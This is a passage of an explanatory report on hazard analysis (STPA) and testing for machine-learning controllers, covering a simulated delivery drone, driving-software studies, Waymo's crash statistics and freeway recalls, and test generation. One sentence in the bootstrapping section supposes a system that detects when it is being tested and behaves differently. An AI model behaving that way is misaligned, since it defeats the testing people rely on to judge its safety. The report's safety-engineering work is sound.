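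1. Analysts divide the mission into phases and test the policy on each one, although developers still train it on the whole mission.
2. They disturb the simulation, for example with wind, sensor noise or slow motors, and study the flights that go wrong.
3. They use the results to restrict where the system may operate and to change its rewards and training, then repeat the analysis.

Their demonstration uses a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and violating that separation is the first hazard on their list. They trained the policy for 20 million steps and divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance. In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a target on the other side.

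| Wind | Successful flights out of 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 11 | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 8 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent.

In calm air, the drone reached the other side every time, but it violated the minimum separation on the way. The first hazard on the list therefore occurred in the easiest condition, and a team that tracked only completed flights, not separation, would have missed it.

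The results do not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. The drone entered a hazardous state even without wind, and at 4.5 m/s one of 20 flights failed. Twenty flights are also very few, since a policy that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time. Real forests also fall outside these conditions, because their trees vary in size.

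The wind limit also creates a new requirement. The drone has lidar, GPS and motion sensors but no wind gauge, so someone has to decide how the drone or its operator will know when the wind is too strong.

Dividing the mission into phases makes testing manageable, and it revealed a weakness in one phase. But the transitions between phases also need testing, because a drone tested only from the same starting position may behave differently when it arrives from the previous phase too fast or off course.

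The list of unsafe control actions is looser than in ordinary STPA because every entry concerns a command called "obstacle avoidance", which describes the drone's behaviour and is not a separate signal from the network. A braking controller's log would show whether and when it sent "brake fully". For the drone, analysts have to judge from the flight path whether it was avoiding the tree, and a turn that starts too late can look much like one that is too weak. Senczyszyn and colleagues mainly blame the strength of the response. In wind it was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong, but their list covers the weak response and not the strong one.

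They then added training stages of 3 million steps each at every wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report how the retrained drone performed. The study therefore shows that the method can find weaknesses in a policy, but not that it can correct them.

### Inside the model and back through its development

Analysts can also examine the network's internal structure and how it was built. DeepSTPA, a 2023 method, extends the control structure to the whole machine-learning lifecycle and models the network layer by layer to look for root causes. Its developers compared it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system.

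*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis in the same two directions for a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on motorways. The car uses "modular end-to-end" driving, in which separate networks for tasks such as perception and planning are connected by defined interfaces and are trained together. The paper lists 14 representative unsafe control actions across five stages of development and use. The table paraphrases one from each stage, with a possible cause.

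| Stage | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering scenarios | Leaving out traffic that weaves between lanes near slip roads | Ignoring regional differences in road design |
| Preparing data | Failing to resolve conflicting sensor readings at high speed | Poor sensor calibration |
| Training | Training a perception module that detects small debris poorly | Too few examples, poor labels or an unsuitable network |
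| Verification | Overlooking conflicts between vehicles' paths in dense traffic | Test scenarios that leave out such traffic |
| Deployment | Not asking the driver to take over outside the operational design domain | A monitor that responds poorly to sudden changes |

The list gives developers something to change at each stage. For example, if the training scenarios lack tunnel entrances, a team can add them before the car reaches its first tunnel.

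Kou and colleagues write that ordinary STPA would miss most of their entries because it concentrates on operation. That may be true of how people often use STPA, but the method is not limited to operation. The *STPA Handbook* recommends starting before engineers have made their design decisions, and STAMP treats managers and engineers as controllers. Kou and colleagues also overlook DeepSTPA when they write that all current methods treat deep-learning models as black boxes.

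A more serious weakness is that the analysis does not determine which of three possible causes explains the poor detection of debris. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, if the labels are wrong, adding more pictures labelled the same way will not help. Kou and colleagues did not train or test a car, so they identified plausible hazards without showing that any of them occurs.

Dividing the car's software into modules also explains less than it seems to. Each module is still a network that nobody can interpret. Because the modules are trained together, one may learn to compensate for another's errors. Replacing the perception module with a more accurate one could then make the driving worse. The approach also helps little with a single network that converts camera images directly into commands, because there are no interfaces at which to divide it.

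### Data and training as controlled processes

People decide which data to collect, how to score a model and when to release it. Analysts can treat these decisions as control actions and the dataset or model as the controlled process. Analysts then have much of the information that a trained controller lacks, because developers can write down a release rule and explain what they believed about the model.

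*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) uses this idea to analyse a tool at the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation. The tool reads managers' weekly reports and flags problems that may affect several customers. In one of its 13 control loops, the model's developer is the controller and model tuning is the controlled process. The developer sets tuning criteria, receives training results as feedback, and compares the false alarm rate with the allowed rate. The whole analysis produced 155 loss scenarios and more than 100 proposed remedies, including selecting training data better and monitoring the model's inputs.

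One of their constraints shows how a tuning criterion can itself be unsafe. It is meant to limit missed risks, but it sets a requirement on the true negative rate, the share of harmless items that the tool correctly ignores. That rate measures false alarms, so a tool that ignored every report would score perfectly. A separate constraint covers the detection of real risks, so the error might not matter in practice, but a developer who worked from the first constraint alone could tune the model in the wrong direction.

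Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, developed a broader guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) from three case studies:

| System | Type of model | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A doctor |
| Personalised insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning | An insulin pump, automatically |
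| Image generation for storyboards | Text-to-image model | An artist |

Researchers drew nine control diagrams, three for each of three systems. For the sepsis warning, the controllers include the teams that collect and process the data and the manager of the hospital's database. The data processing team could, for example, introduce an error before training begins by choosing the wrong clinical variables. Across the cases, developers often train models on data that other people collected earlier, and have no established way to tell those people about problems with it. Analysts can find this missing feedback path without understanding the trained model's weights.

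PHASE also allows a component's role to change. The sepsis model normally advises a doctor, who can ignore it. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the model's warnings, the model in effect controls them. An accuracy test would give the same result in both cases, but a false alarm is more likely to lead to unnecessary treatment when the doctor must act on it.

Rismani and colleagues found that the search for unsafe control actions needed little modification. They added a class of loss scenarios that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than people update its safeguards. "Unique" is too strong, because the *STPA Handbook* already covers control algorithms that become inadequate as things change, and ordinary software receives updates too. But retraining makes the problem more severe, because developers cannot always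 tell which behaviours their change will affect.

If developers retrain the drone's controller for strong wind, "release the new policy" becomes a control action. This action is unsafe if retraining has made the landings worse, and developers will not know that if they repeat only the wind tests. A programmer can often show that a change to the obstacle rule does not affect the landing code, but the same weights in the drone's network affect every phase of flight, so the team has to repeat all the tests.

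PHASE is less convincing about the trained controller itself. Rismani and colleagues suggest that for an insulin-dosing agent, analysts could treat the agent's map of its environment as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm. But many policies have no separate map, and the trained policy determines the dose. The policy's behavior can differ greatly from what designers asked for in the reward. For example, the drone's original reward included basic safety constraints, but the drone still flew too close to the tree.

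The evidence for PHASE is the three case studies and a pilot with students. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image generator, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The evidence shows that the concepts can describe very different AI systems, but not that the analysis makes them safer. The developers also reported limited control over what their models learn, which limits what better control of the training can achieve.

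### Adding controllers around the model

Many products that use machine learning have almost no safeguards to analyse. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) therefore start from the hazards and work out which controllers to add. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used a language model to help list 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. For each of the 50, they generated 10 to 15 possible controllers or design changes.

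The chatbot's design includes a dashboard on which an operator can monitor its performance. When the designers analysed the dashboard as part of the control structure, they realised that nothing ensured that anyone would look at it, or would keep checking it after too many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a monthly check-in with the operator. They also analysed data scientists' decisions to change the underlying language model. Upgrading the model is unsafe if the data scientists have not checked how the new version works with the source of trail information.

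A controller outside the model can block the model's errors even when nobody can explain them. For instance, software could look up official closures and remove closed trails from a hiking chatbot's answers. This would work even if developers did not know whether the chatbot had misread the data, failed to follow its instructions or invented the trail.

Hong and colleagues did not test whether their additions reduce harm, and their choice of hazards to address is odd. They designed controllers for poor personalisation, missing performance monitoring and the inability to withdraw consent, but not for recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which seems the most likely of their published examples to injure someone. One of their listed hazards, "System lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing remedy rather than a hazardous state. They acknowledge that the analysis quickly became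 unmanageable, and a list of 1,159 hazards makes it easy to overlook the serious ones.

### Can experiments replace an explanation?

Engineers often rely on experiments when they lack a full explanation. Experiments on a policy can reveal conditions in which it fails and show whether a change helped. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies correlations between conditions and failures, and that causal understanding of the network's decisions "remains limited".

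The drone could be failing at 9 m/s for several reasons, so a designer cannot work out what to fix from a correlation with wind. The table lists possible ways for engineers to distinguish these reasons.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Remedy if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has learned to fly only in calm air | Train a copy in wind and compare the two | More varied training |
| Tilting the drone distorts its lidar readings | Give the policy the true distance from the simulator | Better sensing |
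| The motors cannot produce enough thrust | Check whether the motors reach their limits | Stronger motors or a lower wind limit |
| The reward makes close passes worthwhile | Retrain with a larger penalty for close passes | A different reward |

Senczyszyn and colleagues chose more wind training and a new penalty but reported no test of the other two explanations. Training may not be enough in an 18 m/s wind. The drone's maximum permitted speed is 15 m/s, and if that limit applies to airspeed, no policy can make the drone advance against such a wind.

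Simulator experiments that change one part of the control loop at a time can support a causal explanation without anyone inspecting the network's weights. STPA supplies the possible causes, and the experiments help eliminate the wrong ones. This is enough for many design decisions. For example, an engineer who learns that the lidar is at fault can replace it without knowing how the network uses its readings.

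Experiments cannot fully replace an explanation of the policy, because they cover only the conditions testers chose. Senczyszyn and colleagues list seven disturbances that testers can vary numerically, including wind, fog and sensor delay. Testing every combination of five values for each disturbance would take 78,125 conditions, or more than 1.5 million flights at 20 per condition. They propose reducing the work by sampling the critical regions more heavily, but testers must first identify those regions.

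Even then, there would be gaps between the tested values. An engineer who can read the rule "brake fully at 46 metres" knows what the controller will do at a reported distance of 45.3 metres without testing it. With a trained policy, she must still assume that similar inputs produce similar outputs. Where that assumption is too risky, designers can give the final decision to a separate controller with written rules, such as one that stops the drone before it comes within 0.25 metres of a tree. Analysts can examine that controller with ordinary STPA, although it still depends on the drone's sensors and on brakes or motors that can stop the drone in time.

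## What can conventional testing show about safety?

Testers put a real component or vehicle in a situation and record what it does. The result reflects every cause that affects its behavior, including causes no analyst has thought of. If a corroded connector slows a car's braking, a braking test can reveal the delay even if no analyst included the connector in a control structure. Testers can also measure a neural network's performance without understanding the network, which is a great advantage with a controller like the forest drone's.

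Testing also shows how often failures occur. Analysts can use STPA to identify that a detector might miss a person lying down, but not how often it does. Regulators need such frequencies, which have to come from observation, to decide whether driverless taxis do more good than harm.

### Kinds of testing evidence

What a good result supports depends on what the testers tested and how they chose the situations.

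| Evidence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Component benchmark | The model's error rate on data like the test data | Whether its errors endanger anyone |
| Simulation | The software copes with the simulated situations | Whether the simulator resembles the road |
| Scenario test | The car handles one scripted situation, such as a child running out between parked cars | How often that situation arises, and how the car handles others |
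| Track test | Real sensors, tyres and brakes work together in a few staged situations | Ordinary traffic and rare events |
| Service record | The rate of crashes in actual use so far | Very rare losses, new conditions and new software |

A benchmark can miss a danger even when the component it tests performs perfectly. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the driverless-taxi company Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. A perfect score for detecting floods would not have prevented this, because the cars had already detected the water.

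*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out three conditions for estimating a failure rate from test results. Testers must draw tests at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system will meet in use, reproduce the real environment, and judge correctly whether each test passed. Scenario and track tests usually break the first condition because testers choose difficult situations on purpose. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but if a car fails 2 of 100 hard scenarios, testers can't infer that it will fail on 2 percent of its journeys.

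The appeal of simulation is volume, since a company can simulate far more miles than it can drive. But those miles are evidence only about the causes of crashes that the simulator reproduces. The true crash rate is the sum of two parts:

λ = λ(modelled) + λ(unmodelled)

More simulated miles give a better estimate of how a car drives in the conditions the simulator models, but no information about how it drives in conditions the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulator doesn't include spray from wet roads, even ten billion simulated miles provide no evidence about how the car drives in spray.

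In a simulation study, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted the company's software for one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about crashes that people cause. But human crashes include few of the mistakes that only an automated car would make, such as driving off with a pedestrian underneath, as a Cruise car did.

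### How many miles without a death?

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record proves. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then e^(−λn). If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, the natural question is how high λ could be. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

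e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a fleet drives 100 million miles with no fatal crashes, we can be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate is at most about 3 per 100 million miles. By the same calculation, a car that passes 30 identical track tests could still fail about one time in ten.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them this far without a death:

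2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years, which is too long for a test programme before launch.

Even this distance would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that they had at most a tenth of the human death rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. If one death occurred, the 3 in the rule would become about 4.7, and the company would need 435 million miles to show that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers.

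### What Waymo's record establishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
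| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These differences are too large for luck to explain. The injury rate corresponds to about 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for average human drivers. For serious injuries, there were about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. The count of 3 could rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. Even if the true number were 10, the reduction would be 83 percent.

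The benchmark involves some judgement because many drivers never report their crashes to the police. Waymo assumed that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raised the human injury rate to match. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be large, at about 74 percent. Waymo did not adjust the airbag and serious-injury figures, so those reductions don't depend on the assumption.

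An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reaches a similar result. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Because the analysis covers some of the same driving as Waymo's own, it checks the company's methods more than it adds new evidence. IIHS could not do the same for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish how many miles they drive.

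Together, these results are strong evidence that, on the surface streets where it operated, Waymo's fleet was in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average local driver. Drawing control structures could not have established this. However, the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

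Waymo's record does not yet show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, even though its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure assumes no deaths over that distance and uses a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

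Engineers can also use the figures to decide what to investigate next. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The data do not identify which vehicle hit the other. If other drivers are mostly running into Waymo's cars, one possible reason is that the cars brake hard when they don't need to, which an analyst could investigate as an unsafe control action.

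### New software, new places and chosen conditions

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few miles for each version. But passengers ride in cars running the current version, and miles driven by earlier versions are evidence about its safety only if the changes since then did not affect safety.

Suppose a new version has driven 5 million miles without a serious injury. By the 3/n rule, its rate could still be 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times the human benchmark. It would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect that evidence within weeks of a release if it updated most of the fleet at once. By then, the public would already have been exposed to any fault in the new version. Deaths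 are much rarer, so evidence about them would take far longer to collect, and another version would probably be released first.

Waymo says it decides whether each version is ready before releasing it, using a safety framework and a safety case, and treats the crash data as a later check on that process.

Injury rates measured in some cities may not predict the rate in a new one. Waymo's comparison covers five areas, but the company operates in 13, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the size of Waymo's advantage is bound to vary. Waymo's own injury rates vary less, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. This gives some reason to expect a similar rate in another warm American city, but it is little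 help in predicting performance in Minneapolis in January, because none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

The miles are also not a random sample of driving, because Waymo decides where its cars go and customers decide when. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot yet adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison understates the cars' advantage if they do a larger share of their driving then than ordinary traffic does, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

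### Closed lanes without a collision

A fleet can also have a low crash count while repeatedly entering hazardous states. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

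In STPA's terms, a car that fails to recognise the zone has a wrong process model. The misplaced priority is a fault in the control algorithm, like the conflicts in Thomas's tables, where avoiding one hazard leads to another. The two causes need different remedies, because a car that recognises the zone perfectly might still drive into it to avoid something else.

Waymo restricted its freeway driving after both sets of incidents. It then updated the software to address both causes and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

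On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its order barring them from the state's freeways took effect on 11 November, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving elsewhere too. The company says the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

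Waymo issued a second recall over closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported on 23 November that the company was still working on a remedy. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this recall and another issued the same day cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

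The closed-lane incidents don't affect the 82 percent figure, which counts crashes with injuries and excludes freeways, but they were still dangerous. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car with the reaction time and brakes assumed in the earlier examples needs about 85 metres to stop, and a worker could step out from behind a parked truck much closer than that. Whether anyone is hurt then depends on where the workers happen to be standing. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator's letter about the first of these recalls, likewise describes the consequence as an increased risk of a crash, whether or not a crash has happened.

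The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the closures were safe to drive through. Waymo's report on the 13 earlier entries mentions no collision either, but even if all 16 entries ended without one, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the 16 entries as independent. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on the same day, and seven entered them in the Bay Area on another. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers vary. Applying the 3/n rule to a fleet has the same weakness, because a million miles by cars with identical software can contain fewer independent trials than a million miles by different people, especially if the cars keep driving the same routes.

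Counting hazardous states would give regulators and companies more data, because hazardous states are usually more common than losses. In Waymo's school bus recall, for example, investigators can study violations without waiting for a child to be hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA has since begun examining whether the software update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

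### Why testing alone cannot support very high confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can never be enough for the most critical systems. For airliners, regulators require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that none is expected in the combined working lives of all aircraft of a given type. Those aircraft may make up to a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be around one in a billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take a single aircraft about 115,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft more than a century.

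They add that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50 percent. A short calculation gives the same answer. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance of m further hours without a failure is:

n ÷ (n + m)

This is one half when the period of service is as long as the test, and 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, when it is ten times as long.

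Airliners nevertheless meet their target, because engineers also examine the design and how the manufacturer built the aircraft, which gives them some confidence that it contains no serious faults. Suppose they are 95 percent confident of this before testing begins. After a clean test of n hours, the chance of another 10n hours without a failure is then at least 96 percent, even on the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. Without that prior confidence, the same test supported only a 9 percent chance, so nearly all of the increase comes from the analysis.

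The method depends on that prior confidence being justified. If the engineers should have been 50 percent confident instead of 95, the guaranteed chance drops to about 60 percent. Engineers' confidence can be misplaced, as it was when those who questioned Lockheed Martin about Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software came away with no concerns.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding of learned components is currently infeasible, so they would trust these components as little as possible and surround them with simpler monitoring systems. Similarly, Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rate required for safety-critical systems, which he puts at around one failure per 100 million hours.

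Waymo's record covers 271.3 million miles, or about 9 million hours at an average of 30 mph. For a type of failure that never happened in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on its rate of about one in 3 million hours. That limit is more than 30 times the rate Sifakis asks for and more than 300 times the rate for airliners.

Whether cars need to be as safe as airliners is less clear. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a purely technical target might be one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the American rate. They think the public may insist on cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby are probably right that people will be less forgiving of machines, but one executive's opinion is weak evidence for a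 specific number.

Whether their argument applies depends largely on the number. A large taxi fleet can show from its service record that it is no worse than human drivers. To show that its death rate is a thousandth of the human rate, it would have to drive 275 billion miles without a death, which is about as far as all vehicles in the United States travel in a month.

A company can also build up its evidence in stages, which is called bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a small fleet needs perhaps 100,000 hours of safe operation in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing can support that if prior confidence is strong. The first year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Philip Koopman objects that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider bootstrapping ethical if the initial risk is already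 tolerable.

Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past. That assumption can fail after a software update, a move onto freeways or an expansion to a new city. It can also fail if the system detects when it is being tested and behaves differently.

### What testing finds that analysis misses

An analyst can examine only the system as she understands it. Tests and service expose the places where that understanding is wrong.

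Some of these errors are assumptions about people. Waymo recalled its software in November over its response to officers directing traffic by hand. In the collision that led to the recall, the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal. An analyst considering hand signals might easily list only "officer present" and "officer absent" as contexts, and miss the case where an officer is still directing traffic but the car cannot see them.

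Other errors concern physics. Mars Polar Lander's designers could have drawn a perfect control structure and still not known that unfolding the legs would produce a false touchdown signal. Engineers learned this by unfolding real legs in tests. Similarly, an analyst can assume a braking rate for a car, but somebody has to test the car on a track to see whether it achieves that rate.

Tests can also show that something an analyst dismissed as rare is more common than assumed. In the earlier fog example, the camera and radar both missed the pedestrian in one of every million encounters, not one in every 100 million as the engineers had calculated. Fleet records could expose this mistake fairly quickly. In 3 million encounters there is a 95 percent chance of at least one joint miss, which would be very unlikely if the engineers were right. Confirming a rate of one in 100 million would take about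 300 million encounters without a joint miss, a hundred times as many.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs don't fully work and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. Airlines benefit from this because they promptly report incidents as well as accidents, and investigators look for the causes. A driverless-car company can benefit in the same way only if it also investigates incidents that cause no harm, for example by treating each of 13 harmless trips through a construction zone as a fault to explain.

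## How are identified hazards turned into tests, monitors and safety arguments?

A loss scenario gives testers a specific situation to try, and the test result shows whether the analysts' model of the system was right. To combine analysis with testing, engineers record which requirements, tests and monitors address each hazard, a practice called traceability.

### From a hazard to a monitor

The earlier delayed-reading example shows how the links connect. The car needed 43.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and its AEB braked at a reported 46 metres. But the readings were 0.2 seconds old, and in that time the car had travelled farther than the 2.7-metre margin. The margin covers a delay of at most 0.13 seconds. Suppose the engineers set the limit on delay at 0.10 seconds.

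| Link in the chain | Delayed-reading example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Car is too close to an object ahead to stop |
| Safety constraint | AEB must command full braking before the gap falls below the stopping distance |
| Component requirement | Sensors, filter and network together must deliver each reading within 0.10 seconds |
| Test condition | Drive at a dummy truck at 20 m/s on a dry track, with the data network carrying its heaviest expected load |
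| Pass criterion | Every reading arrives within 0.10 seconds, and the brake command comes at a true distance of at least 43.3 metres |
| Monitor in service | If a reading is more than 0.10 seconds old, slow to 13 m/s and record the event |

The test loads the network because the loss scenario involves readings that arrive too late. A tester who knew only that the car should stop for trucks might use a quiet network, where the readings arrive in time.

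The pass criterion refers to the hazardous state because a tester who checked only for a collision could miss the fault in a car with good brakes. A new car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 38.6 metres to stop. With the original 0.2-second delay, it would start braking 42 metres from the dummy and stop 3.4 metres short of it. The same car could hit a real truck once worn tyres had reduced its braking to 6 m/s².

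The monitor's speed limit comes from the same calculation. At 13 m/s, a car travels 2.6 metres during a 0.2-second delay, which is just within the margin. The monitor has to enforce the limit on empty roads too, because a car that starts slowing only when a truck appears won't slow down in time.

Some bad results call for a repair, and others send the analyst back to the model:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to change |
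|---|---|---|
| Readings take 0.16 seconds on the track | A component misses its requirement | The filter or the network |
| Readings arrive on time, but the car stops too late | The brakes respond more slowly than the model assumes | The model, then the braking distance |
| Cars in service record old readings while downloading maps | Nobody considered downloads as a context | The loss scenarios, then the tests |
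| A car brakes late, but its monitor recorded nothing | The sensor's clock is wrong, so old readings look new | The control structure, which needs a check on the clock |

Large projects need a schedule for this work. *STPA and Requirement Decomposition for Assurance* (King, Van Orden and Waters, 2026) matches it to the formal reviews of an American defence programme. Analysts present hazards and the control structure at the requirements review, and unsafe control actions while engineers can still change the architecture. The final audits then check the trace from hazard to requirement to test. Somebody should also check each link when engineers write it. On Mars Polar Lander, the sentence restricting the use of touchdown data was lost between two specifications, and comparing the two at that point would have taken little effort.

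### Generating tests from the analysis

Engineers can write one such chain by hand, but a large system may need hundreds. Abdulkhaleq, in *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems*, automates much of the work for software. His method first combines the variables in a controller's process model into unsafe scenarios and translates these into constraints in temporal logic. For emergency braking, a constraint might be:

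G (gap < stopping distance → brake)

G means "always", so the software must brake whenever the gap is shorter than the stopping distance. Engineers also use the control structure to build a model of how the software should behave. A program called a model checker searches the model for states that violate a constraint. Once the model passes, another program uses it to generate test cases for the real software.

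Abdulkhaleq tried the approach on an adaptive cruise control simulator and on BMW's stop-and-go cruise control. At the car-parts company Continental, he used the analysis and the formal constraints to evaluate the architecture of a fully automated vehicle. The method therefore works with industrial designs, but its tests vary only what the model contains. If the model includes the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speed but not the age of the readings, no generated test will include a late reading.

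ISO 21448 needs a broader set of tests. Its division of driving scenarios into known and unknown, hazardous and not, gives four numbered areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers have to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list its contents. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues propose deriving scenarios from the control structure instead of collecting them and then analysing them. They model three levels of decision: choosing the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and following the chosen path. For a system that drives on motorways while a person stands ready to take over, they identified 13 system-level hazards and 24 control flows.

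Yang and colleagues argue that a complete set of scenarios is possible in theory if the scenarios are derived from the model. That holds only if the model is complete. Their count of control flows excludes the controller that chooses manoeuvres, which they consider the most critical of the three controllers. Their published unsafe control actions are also too general to test. One concerns steering or speed commands that come too early or too late "during unplanned situations", so a tester would still have to choose the situation, the speed and the weather.

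### Searching for failures in simulation

A computer can make some of those choices by searching for conditions in which the system fails. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to failure. Researchers developed it for ACAS X, an American system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft, and learns which ones bring the system closer to failure. Among the paths that end in failure, it looks for the one that maximises:

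Σ log p(xₜ)

Here p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given what has happened so far. Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the probability of the whole path.

Suppose a car can fail in two ways. One requires a single disturbance with a probability of one in a billion. The other requires three independent sensor errors, each with a probability of one in a hundred. The second failure has a probability of one in a million, so it is a thousand times more likely than the first and deserves attention first. Random simulation would produce it about once in a million runs.

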